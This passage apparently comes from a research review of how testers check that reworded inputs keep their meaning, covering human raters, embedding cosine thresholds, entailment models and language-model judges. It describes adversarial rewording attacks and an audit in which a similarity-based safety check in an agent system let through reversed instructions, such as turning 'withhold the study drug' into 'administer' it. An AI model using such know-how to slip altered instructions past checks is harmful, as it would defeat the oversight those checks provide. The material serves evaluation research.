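The CheckThat! comparison treats the raters as correct, but other raters might have voted differently. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human*, reprint votes in which ten people judged whether a film review was human-written or computer-altered. The ten split evenly on one altered review, and two of them judged an unaltered review to be altered. Tonni and colleagues collected their own judgements on a five-point scale, which lets raters express doubt that a yes-or-no question would hide.

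Raters' command of the language can also affect their judgments. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, native speakers gave lower scores for preserved meaning than people with limited proficiency, but proficiency did not affect how accurately participants labelled sentiment. The choice of raters may therefore matter more when they judge meaning than when they assign a simple label.

Native speakers of the same language can understand a sentence differently if their dialects differ. "I'm after eating my dinner" means "I've just eaten" in Irish English, but a reader elsewhere may think the speaker is hungry. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in several languages, matched raters to texts by first or primary language, which would not distinguish between these two readers.

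Raters need specialist knowledge to notice some changes in meaning. Sodium nitrate and sodium nitrite are different compounds, and a lay rater could easily pass a rewrite that swaps them. A lawyer would notice that "the tenant may repair the roof" and "the tenant shall repair the roof" impose different duties. Personal experience can also matter. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites work in which people with lived experience of a text's topic interpreted it differently from graduate students without that experience.

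Judging intent is harder still, because raters must decide what a request is for and whether answering it would do harm. Safety-labelling studies don't ask raters to compare two texts, but they do show how much people differ in judging harm. *BabelSafe* had ten people check each language-model label against a written safety rule. Individual raters agreed with the label for 88.1% of the original queries, 82.8% of those strengthened with attacks and 72.6% of the chatbot responses. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), raters judged prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Agreement between them was 0.55 as measured by kappa, and most disagreements were by one step on a four-point scale of harm. Some of the apparent conflict in such studies is therefore about where to set the boundaries between levels of harm.

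*DICES Dataset* (2023) had 123 US raters judge each of 350 chatbot conversations. The design aimed for roughly equal numbers of raters across combinations of age and ethnic group, according to *GRASP* (2023). White raters agreed with one another more than other groups did, and multiracial raters agreed less. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 on this data, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Age, ethnicity and similar traits predicted the ratings only weakly, so balancing the panel makes it more representative but would leave most of the disagreement in place.

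One option is to ask experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use shared instructions to score 360 chatbot replies to mental health prompts on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually consider 0.40 the minimum for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

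In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of good care. One put safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. More raters would give a steadier average of these views but not reconcile them. The study involved only three experts, who judged the quality of replies rather than whether two texts meant the same thing. A chemist might instead be asked whether two instructions produce the same compound, which is a much narrower question with a factual answer. Expert panels probably help most with questions of that kind.

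The other response is to publish the spread of votes. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had identifiable kinds of content that they considered unsafe but the majority labelled safe. The researchers suggest adding the under-represented groups' rules to the majority's, so that content flagged by any group still counts. This protects minority judgements but flags more content overall.

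For a validity check, a tester can publish the share of raters who say each rewrite keeps the original's meaning, then report the flip rate among rewrites that at least half the raters accepted and among those that at least 90% accepted. If the two rates are close, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the cutoff. If most flips disappear at 90%, the system may have failed mainly on rewrites that raters disagreed about. A certificate needs a definite set of permitted rewrites, so someone still has to choose a cutoff, and even a short synonym table permits more rewrites than a panel could vote on.

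## Similarity thresholds on embeddings

A program that compares embeddings can score thousands of rewrites in the time a panel needs to read a few, so testers often use similarity scores to choose which rewrites to keep. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks image models with reworded instructions, notes that many recent studies filter paraphrases by cosine similarity, with a cutoff that depends on the embedding model.

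The tester embeds the original x and the rewrite x′ with the same model e, and keeps the rewrite if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold τ. The permitted set is then

T(x) = { x′ : cos(e(x), e(x′)) ≥ τ }.

The model embeds each text separately. A difference in meaning can therefore affect the decision only if it changes the angle between the two embeddings.

### What the score measures

Developers train most embedding models on pairs of texts that belong together. Training adjusts the model so that the embeddings of paired texts point in similar directions and those of unrelated texts point elsewhere. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) lists the usual sources of pairs: questions and answers from forums, titles and bodies of web pages, and titles and abstracts of scientific papers. Paired texts rarely mean the same thing. "How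 do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" and "Dab it with salt and cold water" would make a good training pair, but no tester would call the answer a rewrite of the question. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that a model's measure of similarity depends entirely on its training.

This kind of training gives a model little reason to separate opposites. Someone who searches for "is this drug safe in pregnancy" wants pages that say it is unsafe as much as pages that say it is safe. Opposites also tend to appear in the same contexts. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes building a Turkish synonym dictionary, gives this as the reason "hot" and "cold" can score as high as true synonyms.

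A simplified model shows how a reversal can outscore a faithful paraphrase. Suppose that a sentence's embedding is the sum of one vector per word, that every word vector has length 1, and that the vectors of unrelated words are at right angles. Adding "not" to a sentence of n different words gives a cosine of

n / (√n · √(n + 1)) = √(n / (n + 1)),

which is 0.95 for ten words and 0.98 for twenty-five. Now replace every word of the original with a synonym whose vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the word it replaces. The two sentences then have a cosine of 0.8, however long they are. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the negation and rejects the paraphrase. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their cosine is exactly 1.

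Real embedding models take word order into account, but Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that something like this sum is hard to avoid. If a sentence's embedding has to stay close to everything the sentence mentions, the best single direction is roughly the sum of the directions for those things, which is the same in any order. They adapt the argument from work on models that match images with captions. They state it informally, so it explains a tendency but doesn't prove that every model fails.

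*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two edits to a long sentence about funding that "may be available" for Fulbright scholars. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives a higher score, 0.98.

The embedding may still encode a sentence's negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that embed images and captions together, "not" shifts a caption's embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the embedding's length. For embeddings u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a shift of that size leaves a cosine of about 0.95. A difference that another comparison would detect can therefore occur despite a high cosine.

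### Why a cutoff does not define sameness

If one text means the same as a second, and the second means the same as a third, then the first and third mean the same. Similarity above a cutoff doesn't carry over in this way. With a cosine threshold of 0.9, a rewrite whose embedding is 25 degrees from the original's passes, with a cosine of 0.91. A second rewrite that moves the embedding another 25 degrees in the same direction also passes when compared with the first rewrite. But it is 50 degrees from the original, with a cosine of 0.64, so it fails when compared with the original.

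An attack that compares each version only with the previous one can end up far from the original even though every step passes. Comparing every version with the original prevents this, but which texts count as the same then depends on where the tester started. For example, two rewrites that lie 25 degrees from the original on opposite sides are both in its permitted set, but neither is in the other's because they are 50 degrees apart. Proofs that take a region around an embedding as the permitted set have the same problem.

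How strict a cutoff is also depends on the embedding model. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 99.1% to 99.5% between models' answers and reference summaries, although the texts shared few words and one did not necessarily follow from the other. Some embedding models give almost any two texts on the same topic a score near 1, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects very little.

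With other models, a small change in the cutoff greatly changes the permitted set. For *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), researchers had false statements rewritten so that people would believe them. Of these rewrites, 97.69% had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with their originals, but only 65.77% reached 0.90. Raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 would therefore make about a third of the data invalid.

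A stricter similarity threshold can make an evaluation less cautious. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a threshold of 0.90 for reworded questions to medical image models. Rewordings that involved a negation were the furthest from their originals on average, even where the clinical meaning was the same, and they also caused the most flips, at 39.4%. A higher threshold would have discarded more of the rewordings on which the models failed, making the models look more consistent.

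### Fitting the threshold to human judgement

In the founding study of this problem, Morris and colleagues (2020) looked for the cutoffs that match what readers accept. They examined two similar attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which both take replacement words from an embedding adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart. TextFooler accepted replacements with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5.

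Ten crowd workers rated whether each rewrite preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They rated 100 successful rewrites for every combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. One TextFooler rewrite changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text.

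The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". On Mechanical Turk's ready-made form, workers instead rate how similar two texts are, which favours texts that share most of their words. Cosine scores also favour such texts, so a tester who checks a threshold against similarity ratings may find good agreement even where both are wrong in the same way.

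To set the word threshold, they asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose 0.9 from the answers. They then generated rewrites at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was intact. Finally, they ran TextFooler again with both thresholds and a grammar checker, against classifiers built on the language model BERT:

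| Dataset | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, stricter rules | Average rating, original rules | Average rating, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
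| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The table in Morris and colleagues' paper shows that the attack seldom succeeds within a small set of permitted rewrites. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that the models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The stricter rules excluded many rewrites that had changed the meaning, but they probably excluded acceptable ones too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

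The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised success on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, slightly above the original attack's 85.0%, even though the 0.98 sentence threshold and the grammar checker still applied. Removing only the sentence threshold raised success to 45.0%. The length of the reviews is a likely explanation, since a few changed words barely move the embedding of a long text. On Movie Review, where the texts average about 20 words, removing the word threshold raised success only to 52.9%.

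The 0.98 cutoff is also specific to one embedding model, which its developers trained first on sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and then on human similarity ratings. A study that applies the same cutoff to another model's scores has not matched it to human judgement.

Morris and colleagues also showed that a lenient threshold can make an attack's search method look better than it is. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's developers had, which suggested that TextFooler used a better search method. But under TextFooler's loose rules on Movie Review, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. The ranking therefore reversed once the rules were equal, although GeneticAttack's search needed over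 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

### Searching for texts that pass

A threshold that works on ordinary paraphrases may fail against an attack that searches for texts scoring above it. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reworded questions to make a model give an answer that the passage it was given did not support. One of their attacks, GCG, uses the target model's gradients to choose replacement words. They restricted it to rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original was above a threshold, then had a language model check whether the original and the rewrite implied each other.

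At all six similarity thresholds, most of the attack's apparent successes against Google's Gemma 3 1B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B failed the later check. On Gemma, the attack appeared to succeed in every attempt at a threshold of 0.75 and in 93.3% of attempts at 0.95, but only 6.7% of attempts passed the check at either threshold. At 0.99, 80% appeared to succeed and 20% passed, so three quarters of the apparent successes failed. On Llama, four fifths failed at 0.99. These percentages appear to come from only 12 to 15 questions, so the exact values mean little, and the checking model can also be wrong.

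A search for texts that change a model's output tends to select those whose meaning has also changed, as with the synonym swaps in PWWS. Sharma and colleagues therefore use the cosine threshold only to narrow the search, and use the stricter check to make the final decision.

### Weighing lost meaning in the input against the output

Instead of setting a cutoff for the input, a tester can ask whether the output lost more meaning than the input did. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose this for machine translation. Let x be the original sentence and x̂ its rewrite. Let y be a correct translation of x, and let y_M and ŷ_M be the model's translations of x and x̂. A similarity score s_src, between 0 and 1, compares x with x̂, and a similar score s_tgt compares a translation with y. The relative loss in the output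 is

d_tgt = max(0, [s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)] / s_tgt(y, y_M)),

and the attack's score is

S = s_src + d_tgt.

S exceeds 1 exactly when d_tgt > 1 − s_src, meaning that the output lost more than the input.

For the French sentence "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), one attack swaps letters to get "Puorquoi", while an unrestricted attack replaces the word with "construisant" ("building"). Against one French-to-English model, unrestricted changes caused an output loss of 0.256 but left input similarity at only 0.743, so their sum, S, was about 1.00. Letter swaps caused slightly less output loss, 0.236, but kept input similarity at 0.866, so S was 1.10. Replacing words with their neighbours in an embedding gave an S of 0.93. Of these attacks, only letter swaps consistently had an S above 1 across models and languages.

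The result depends on how one measures similarity. Michel and colleagues had people rate pairs of sentences from 0, for completely different or meaningless, to 5, for equal meaning and good form. They then calculated how well three automatic scores correlated with the ratings:

| Score | What it compares | French inputs | English outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Exact word sequences | 0.415 | 0.357 |
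| METEOR | Words, word stems, synonyms and paraphrases | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | Character sequences | 0.586 | 0.497 |

Michel and colleagues chose chrF, although its lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French. Even a correlation of 0.586 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained. chrF also barely changes when "not" is added to a sentence. If a rewrite reverses a sentence's meaning and the model translates it correctly, the input similarity stays high but the output becomes less similar to the reference translation y, so the formula may count a correct translation as a successful attack.

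The method helps less when the output is a decision such as "complied" or "refused". Michel and colleagues suggest setting d_tgt to 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusting the success threshold. If that threshold stayed at 1, any changed decision would count as a success as long as s_src was above zero. Raising it to 1 + τ requires s_src > τ, so the method again depends on a similarity threshold.

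### How well current models separate paraphrases from near-misses

Embedding models have changed a lot since 2020 but still fail to distinguish some opposites. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 of them by converting sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, editing the graphs and turning them back into text. Two people checked 200 of the edited sentences and found that at least 98% had changed in meaning. The edited sentence scored at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase did in 31% of cases when the edit introduced an antonym, 29% when it added a negation and 21% when it swapped two participants. When the edit replaced a word with a more general one, such as "snake" with "animal", the figure was 9%.

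The best model, sentence-t5-large, had a combined score of 0.95 when the true paraphrases shared most of their words with the originals, and 0.80 when they shared fewer. *PTEB* (2025) found a similar dependence on wording. When language models paraphrased the texts in existing embedding benchmarks, average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets.

Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, built a harder test from 163 formal catalogues of concepts. Each of its 171,007 cases compares a statement with a paraphrase and a near-miss. For the statement that an online gaming account is a type of online account, the near-miss is that it is a type of online chat account. The best of more than 25 models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, placed the paraphrase closer to the statement than the near-miss in 73.9% of cases. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did so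 in 38.8%, worse than guessing. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters did no better than the small one.

A score below chance partly reflects the test's design. A language model wrote the sentences under instructions to reword the paraphrases and keep much of the original wording in the near-misses. An embedding model that relies on similar wording will therefore pick the wrong sentence more than half the time.

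*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates the effect of wording from that of meaning by comparing reversed instructions with faithful restatements. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but may restate it in entirely new words. In Frias's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. Frias tested nine embedding setups on such pairs in two tasks. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement did.

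Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equal amounts of wording. The two strongest models gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of pairings. Some embeddings therefore distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase, but a single cutoff works poorly because the best cutoff depends on how much wording a pair shares. The best cutoffs for pairs with much shared wording and pairs with little differed by between 0.11 and 0.56. At five cutoffs from existing software and guidance, the average of the accuracy on good rewrites and the accuracy on bad ones never exceeded 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

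Frias audited a safety check in a working system of AI agents. The check was supposed to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, but it accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, with a cosine similarity of 0.961. That is almost the same as the average of 0.962 that Romanou and colleagues reported for edits that preserved the answers to exam questions, although scores from different setups may not be comparable.

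Raising the cutoff would hardly have helped, because the altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993. The score was even less useful for detecting a change from "must" to "should", or a changed quantity, than for detecting a negation. The audit covered one system, used small sets of texts and relied on one person's labels, so it doesn't establish how often such checks fail elsewhere.

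Models also differ in which changes they detect. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that two recent embedding models were almost perfect at detecting that a sentence was about a different person or place. The same models did poorly when "open pizza boxes" became "closed pizza boxes", or when a motorcycle moved from inside a building to outside it. Many changes that matter in a dangerous request are of the second kind, such as changing an instruction to add a substance into one to leave it out.

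Training on near-misses helps with the near-misses in the training data. Babaei Giglou and colleagues raised one model's accuracy from 63.6% to 98.9%, but the gain transferred poorly to related tasks, such as identifying which concepts are subtypes of others. They suspect the model learned to recognise the test's edits. Ralev and colleagues found that adding near-misses to the training data lowered search quality by 8% to 9% for three models and by 40% for a fourth. Many developers build embedding models for search, so they have a reason to leave the weakness in place.

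Ralev and colleagues recommend using the embedding to find candidates and a separate verifier to judge them. The verifier receives a grid of cosine similarities between every token (a word or part of a word) in one text and every token in the other. A common method that uses only the best match for each token still gave near-misses almost the same score as identical texts, because each word still has a close match after "dog" and "man" are swapped. A small neural network trained on the whole grid was much better at separating near-misses from identical texts.

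Testers who keep using cosine similarity can check their setup before relying on it. Frias recommends trying it on pairs that share wording but call for opposite decisions, and on pairs that call for the same decision but share no wording. None of the four software test suites in the audit included a pair of the first kind. Someone other than the person who built the check should also write some of the pairs. One of Frias's attempted repairs scored 75% on test texts from Frias's own project, but only 53% on texts written in a separate session without access to the project's material.

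## Entailment tests and language-model judges

An embedding model processes the original and the rewrite separately, and the two are then compared only by the angle between their vectors. Entailment models and language-model judges process both texts together, so they can compare "withhold" in one with "administer" in the other. An entailment model classifies the logical relation between the texts, while a language-model judge answers a question about them.

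### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if people who accept the first would normally infer the second, according to the definition in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022). Two texts then mean the same if each entails the other, which *Propaganda AI* (2025) states as a formal definition. For an original x and a rewrite x′:

x ≡ x′ if and only if x ⇒ x′ and x′ ⇒ x.

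Suppose the original is "Ana dissolved the tablet in warm water" and the rewrite is "Ana dissolved the tablet in water". If the original is true, the rewrite must be true too, so the original entails the rewrite. The rewrite doesn't entail the original, because it would also be true if the water was cold. Checking only whether the original entails the rewrite would therefore let through rewrites that leave out details, while checking only the other direction would let through rewrites that add them.

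An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral (the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true). The tester runs it twice, swapping the premise and hypothesis the second time. If the texts are answers to a question, the tester can first attach the question to each answer, as *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) describes.

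The tester must then combine the two results. *RAmBLA* (2024), a framework for testing biomedical assistants, lists three ways to do it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.98 that the first tablet sentence entails the second, but only 0.10 that the second entails the first, with "neutral" the most likely label in that direction. The pair fails if the rule requires entailment both ways, but passes if one direction can be neutral. The third method averages the two probabilities to get 0.54, so the verdict depends on the cutoff.

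Entailment is harder to apply to questions and requests because they are neither true nor false. One solution is to say that one question entails another if every full answer to the first also answers the second. By that test, "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?" entails "What removes a red wine stain from white cloth?", but the second doesn't entail the first, because a product's name answers only the second. Researchers often give questions to an entailment model without defining entailment between questions.

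### Where entailment models fail

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, compared short correct answers with longer ones, such as "It is Paris" with a full sentence that names Paris as France's capital. Across 1,000 such pairs, entailment models gave an average score of only 0.29. An entailment test may therefore discard many rewrites that differ from the original mainly in length. Hoche and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if both are correct, which is closer to label preservation than to literal content, so a stricter tester would want some of these rejections. An ordinary sentence embedding had the opposite fault, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between a correct answer and a version with the key fact changed.

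Entailment models can also learn shortcuts. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* cites work in which models given only the hypothesis chose the right label 67% of the time on one widely used dataset, compared with about 34% for always choosing the most common label. If the writers of the examples often used "not" for contradictions, a model could learn to rely on that word without comparing the texts. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) found that entailment models give inconsistent verdicts when a sentence is replaced by an equivalent one. Testers use entailment models to look for this same fault in other systems.

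Entailment models have an advantage over language-model judges when the rewrite may be a jailbreak. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) points out that an entailment model only assigns labels, so a hostile text can't get it to carry out instructions. An entailment model is also faster than a language model and gives the same output every time.

### The question put to a judge

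A language-model judge can handle texts that entailment models were not trained on. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) switched to such a judge for incomplete sentences and asked it whether one string entailed the other. Most testers instead ask directly whether two texts have the same meaning, and the wording of their question determines which sense of "meaning" the judge applies.

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the judge answers YES or NO to whether two questions are interchangeable, carry the same assumptions and could be answered in the same way. The judge in *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first extracts the question being asked, then checks for added conditions and changed facts before giving a verdict of 1 or 0. Its prompt allows any change of style, but the prompt that Faghih and colleagues use forbids a change of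 sentiment, so a rewrite in an angry tone could pass the *Hallucination-R1* check and fail the other. Zhou and colleagues asked their judge about intent instead. Judges that score how harmful a reply is have a different task.

The wording of the judge's own prompt can also affect its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied this using several versions of each prompt, and relied on human annotators and an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to establish that the versions meant the same thing. The test of the judges therefore depended on two further validity checks.

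Some testers ask the judge the same question several times and take the majority answer. As with a panel of human raters, this reduces random error, but if the judge gets a question wrong more than half the time, the majority answer is even more likely to be wrong. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word, the answers are nearly identical, so repetition adds very little.

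Another option is to accept only confident verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested a small judge, Qwen 1.5 4B, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. If pairs rated 4 or more count as equivalent, 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent, and it accepted 57% of all the equivalent pairs. When only verdicts with a probability of at least 0.98 were accepted, 92% of the accepted pairs were equivalent, but the judge accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. That works out to 24 pairs accepted, 22 of them equivalent, and 316 equivalent pairs rejected.

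The first figure also depends on the cutoff the researchers chose for the human ratings. If a rating of 3 is enough to count as the same meaning, the share of pairs the judge accepted that qualify rises from 64% to 94%.

### How often judges agree with people

Faghih and colleagues report the most favourable recent figures. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and judge the results, then required an entailment score of at least 0.75 in both directions. Five annotators assessed whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. Agreement ranged from 92.4% on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, to 98.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

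Those figures describe paraphrases that had passed the checks, so they measure false acceptance, not how many good paraphrases the checks discarded. GSM8K questions had 8.44 paraphrases each on average. If 7.6% of paraphrases are bad and the errors are independent, nearly half the questions have at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues count a model as reliable on a question only if it answers every version correctly, so a single bad paraphrase can make a reliable model count as unreliable on that question.

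A repeat of the GSM8K analysis added a second judge that also had to accept each paraphrase, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. The table shows how often a model's answer to the original question differed from its most common answer across the paraphrases.

| | GPT-4.1-mini as only judge | GPT-5.4-mini must also accept | GPT-5 must also accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases per question | 8.44 | 4.37 | 7.30 |
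| Mismatch, GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 11.56% | 12.77% |
| Mismatch, Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Mismatch, Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.69% | 2.91% |
| Mismatch, GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| Mismatch, GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is, and this holds for the weaker models. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, adding GPT-5 as a judge removed about half the mismatches, though the counts are small (roughly 26 questions fell to 13). More of the apparent inconsistency may come from the validity check when the model under test is better.

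Other studies report agreement in ways that are easy to mistake for stronger evidence than they provide. Yu and colleagues compared pass rates on TruthfulQA paraphrases. The judge DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5%, two other judges accepted 83.7% and 85.8%, and human annotators accepted 83.0% of a sample of 500 pairs. Similar pass rates don't show that people and judges accepted the same pairs. At those rates, DeepSeek-V3 and the annotators could agree on between about 70% and 96% of them.

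Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge paraphrases that GPT-4o had written. Its scores on a five-point quality scale matched the rounded average of three experts' ratings 83.3% of the time. But about 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5, so a judge could match them often without telling good paraphrases from slightly worse ones. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was only 0.447. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges scored how closely five answers to the same question agreed in meaning. Their scores matched two experts' consensus exactly in 66% of 100 cases and came within one point in 91%.

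Judges also disagree with one another, mostly about what to reject. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to check GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on paraphrases. GPT-5-mini rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. The false negative rate, which concerns paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini rejected and GPT-5-mini accepted, was 8% to 9% on one dataset and 36% to 52% on the other.

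### The perturber catalogue

IBM's perturber shows what can happen when a judge disagrees with the person who wrote a rule. Tran built it so that "typos" would mean the same edit from one study to the next. A program sends it a text and the name of a perturbation, and gets back the changed text. Its 68 perturbations fall into 11 families. Ten families change words, characters, layout, JSON schemas, conventions such as date formats, padding at the edges, framing, phrasing, the way a task is posed, or hidden content. The eleventh is a control that returns the text unchanged. Most perturbations run fixed code, but those that paraphrase or reframe a text call a language model.

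Tran treats eight perturbations as out of scope because they add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. The rest are supposed to preserve meaning. To test this, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B, a different model from the one that writes the paraphrases, judge 313 pairs built from six source texts, with three samples per pair at temperature zero. The average same-meaning rate was 0.67 for the in-scope perturbations and 0.15 for the out-of-scope ones.

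The gap shows that the judge wasn't accepting everything. But 0.67 is low for a catalogue of changes that preserve meaning, and scores varied widely by type of change. Changes of layout, conventions and padding scored 1.00, and word-level edits 0.74. Character edits, added framing and rewrites of JSON schemas scored low. Tran attributes the schema result to there being only one or two JSON texts among the six, and calls the character edits and added framing "low by design".

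That phrase covers two different explanations. For character edits, Tran argues that a reader still recovers the meaning, so the judge is wrong. This is plausible for alternating capitals but less so for dropped vowels. Tran's example turns "hello" into "hll", which could equally be "hill", "hall" or "hell". For added framing, Tran writes that the judge "reasonably reads" the result "as a changed message". Tran thus concedes that the meaning changes in at least one sense, yet framing stays in scope.

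Low scores for excluded perturbations therefore count as evidence that the judge works, while low scores for included ones don't count against the classification. The evaluation exposed two programming faults, which Tran fixed, but a low score alone was not enough to exclude a perturbation. The paper doesn't print the judge's question, so readers can't tell whether the judge was asked about content, answer or intent, and the verdict on framing depends on that.

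The judge also accepted at least one doubtful rewrite. A perturbation meant to restructure a task while keeping its answer turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the two as the same. Tran's table cuts the rewrite off there, but a question that opens this way almost certainly asks for a reason, so "Paris" would not answer it. The pair appears as the typical meaning-preserving example for its family.

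Tran paired the judge with edit distance, a measure of how many characters changed, to check that "same" verdicts weren't all for nearly identical texts. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge, and Tran set it aside as redundant for this purpose. But with a correlation of that size, the two checks could still disagree on many pairs, and a person could have reviewed those pairs.

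The same judge approved twelve small edits that changed a model's answer to a science question. Readers can check these edits themselves. One changed "What best describes skin?" to "Whaft best describeSS skin?", which is clearly the same question, but the model's answer changed from "flexible" to "brittle".

### The circularity objection

In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was one of the 13 models tested. The objection to such designs is that related models may misread text in the same way. If a model drops a condition when paraphrasing a question, it may miss the omission when judging the paraphrase and again when answering it. Its answer then stays the same, and the model looks consistent despite the bad paraphrase. If it misreads a good paraphrase, it may reject it as the judge and so remove a question it would have got wrong.

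*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) measured the second effect for grammar rather than meaning. In each sentence pair in its benchmarks, one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. Many native speakers judged each pair, and then models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did the same. On the English benchmark, when asked to choose the more natural sentence, the models agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Most labels were right, so a judge could score well while rarely objecting to one. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, whereas a single person caught 47%.

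The models' objections were also biased toward harder pairs. Among pairs whose label people supported, ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the main filter, a Google model, flagged as faulty than on those it accepted. The gap was smaller, at 13.7 points, for pairs that one person flagged. Deleting the pairs the filter flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. The models' ranking barely changed, so the filter mainly distorted their absolute scores. Tang and Qu found a similar gap between flagged and accepted pairs in Dutch.

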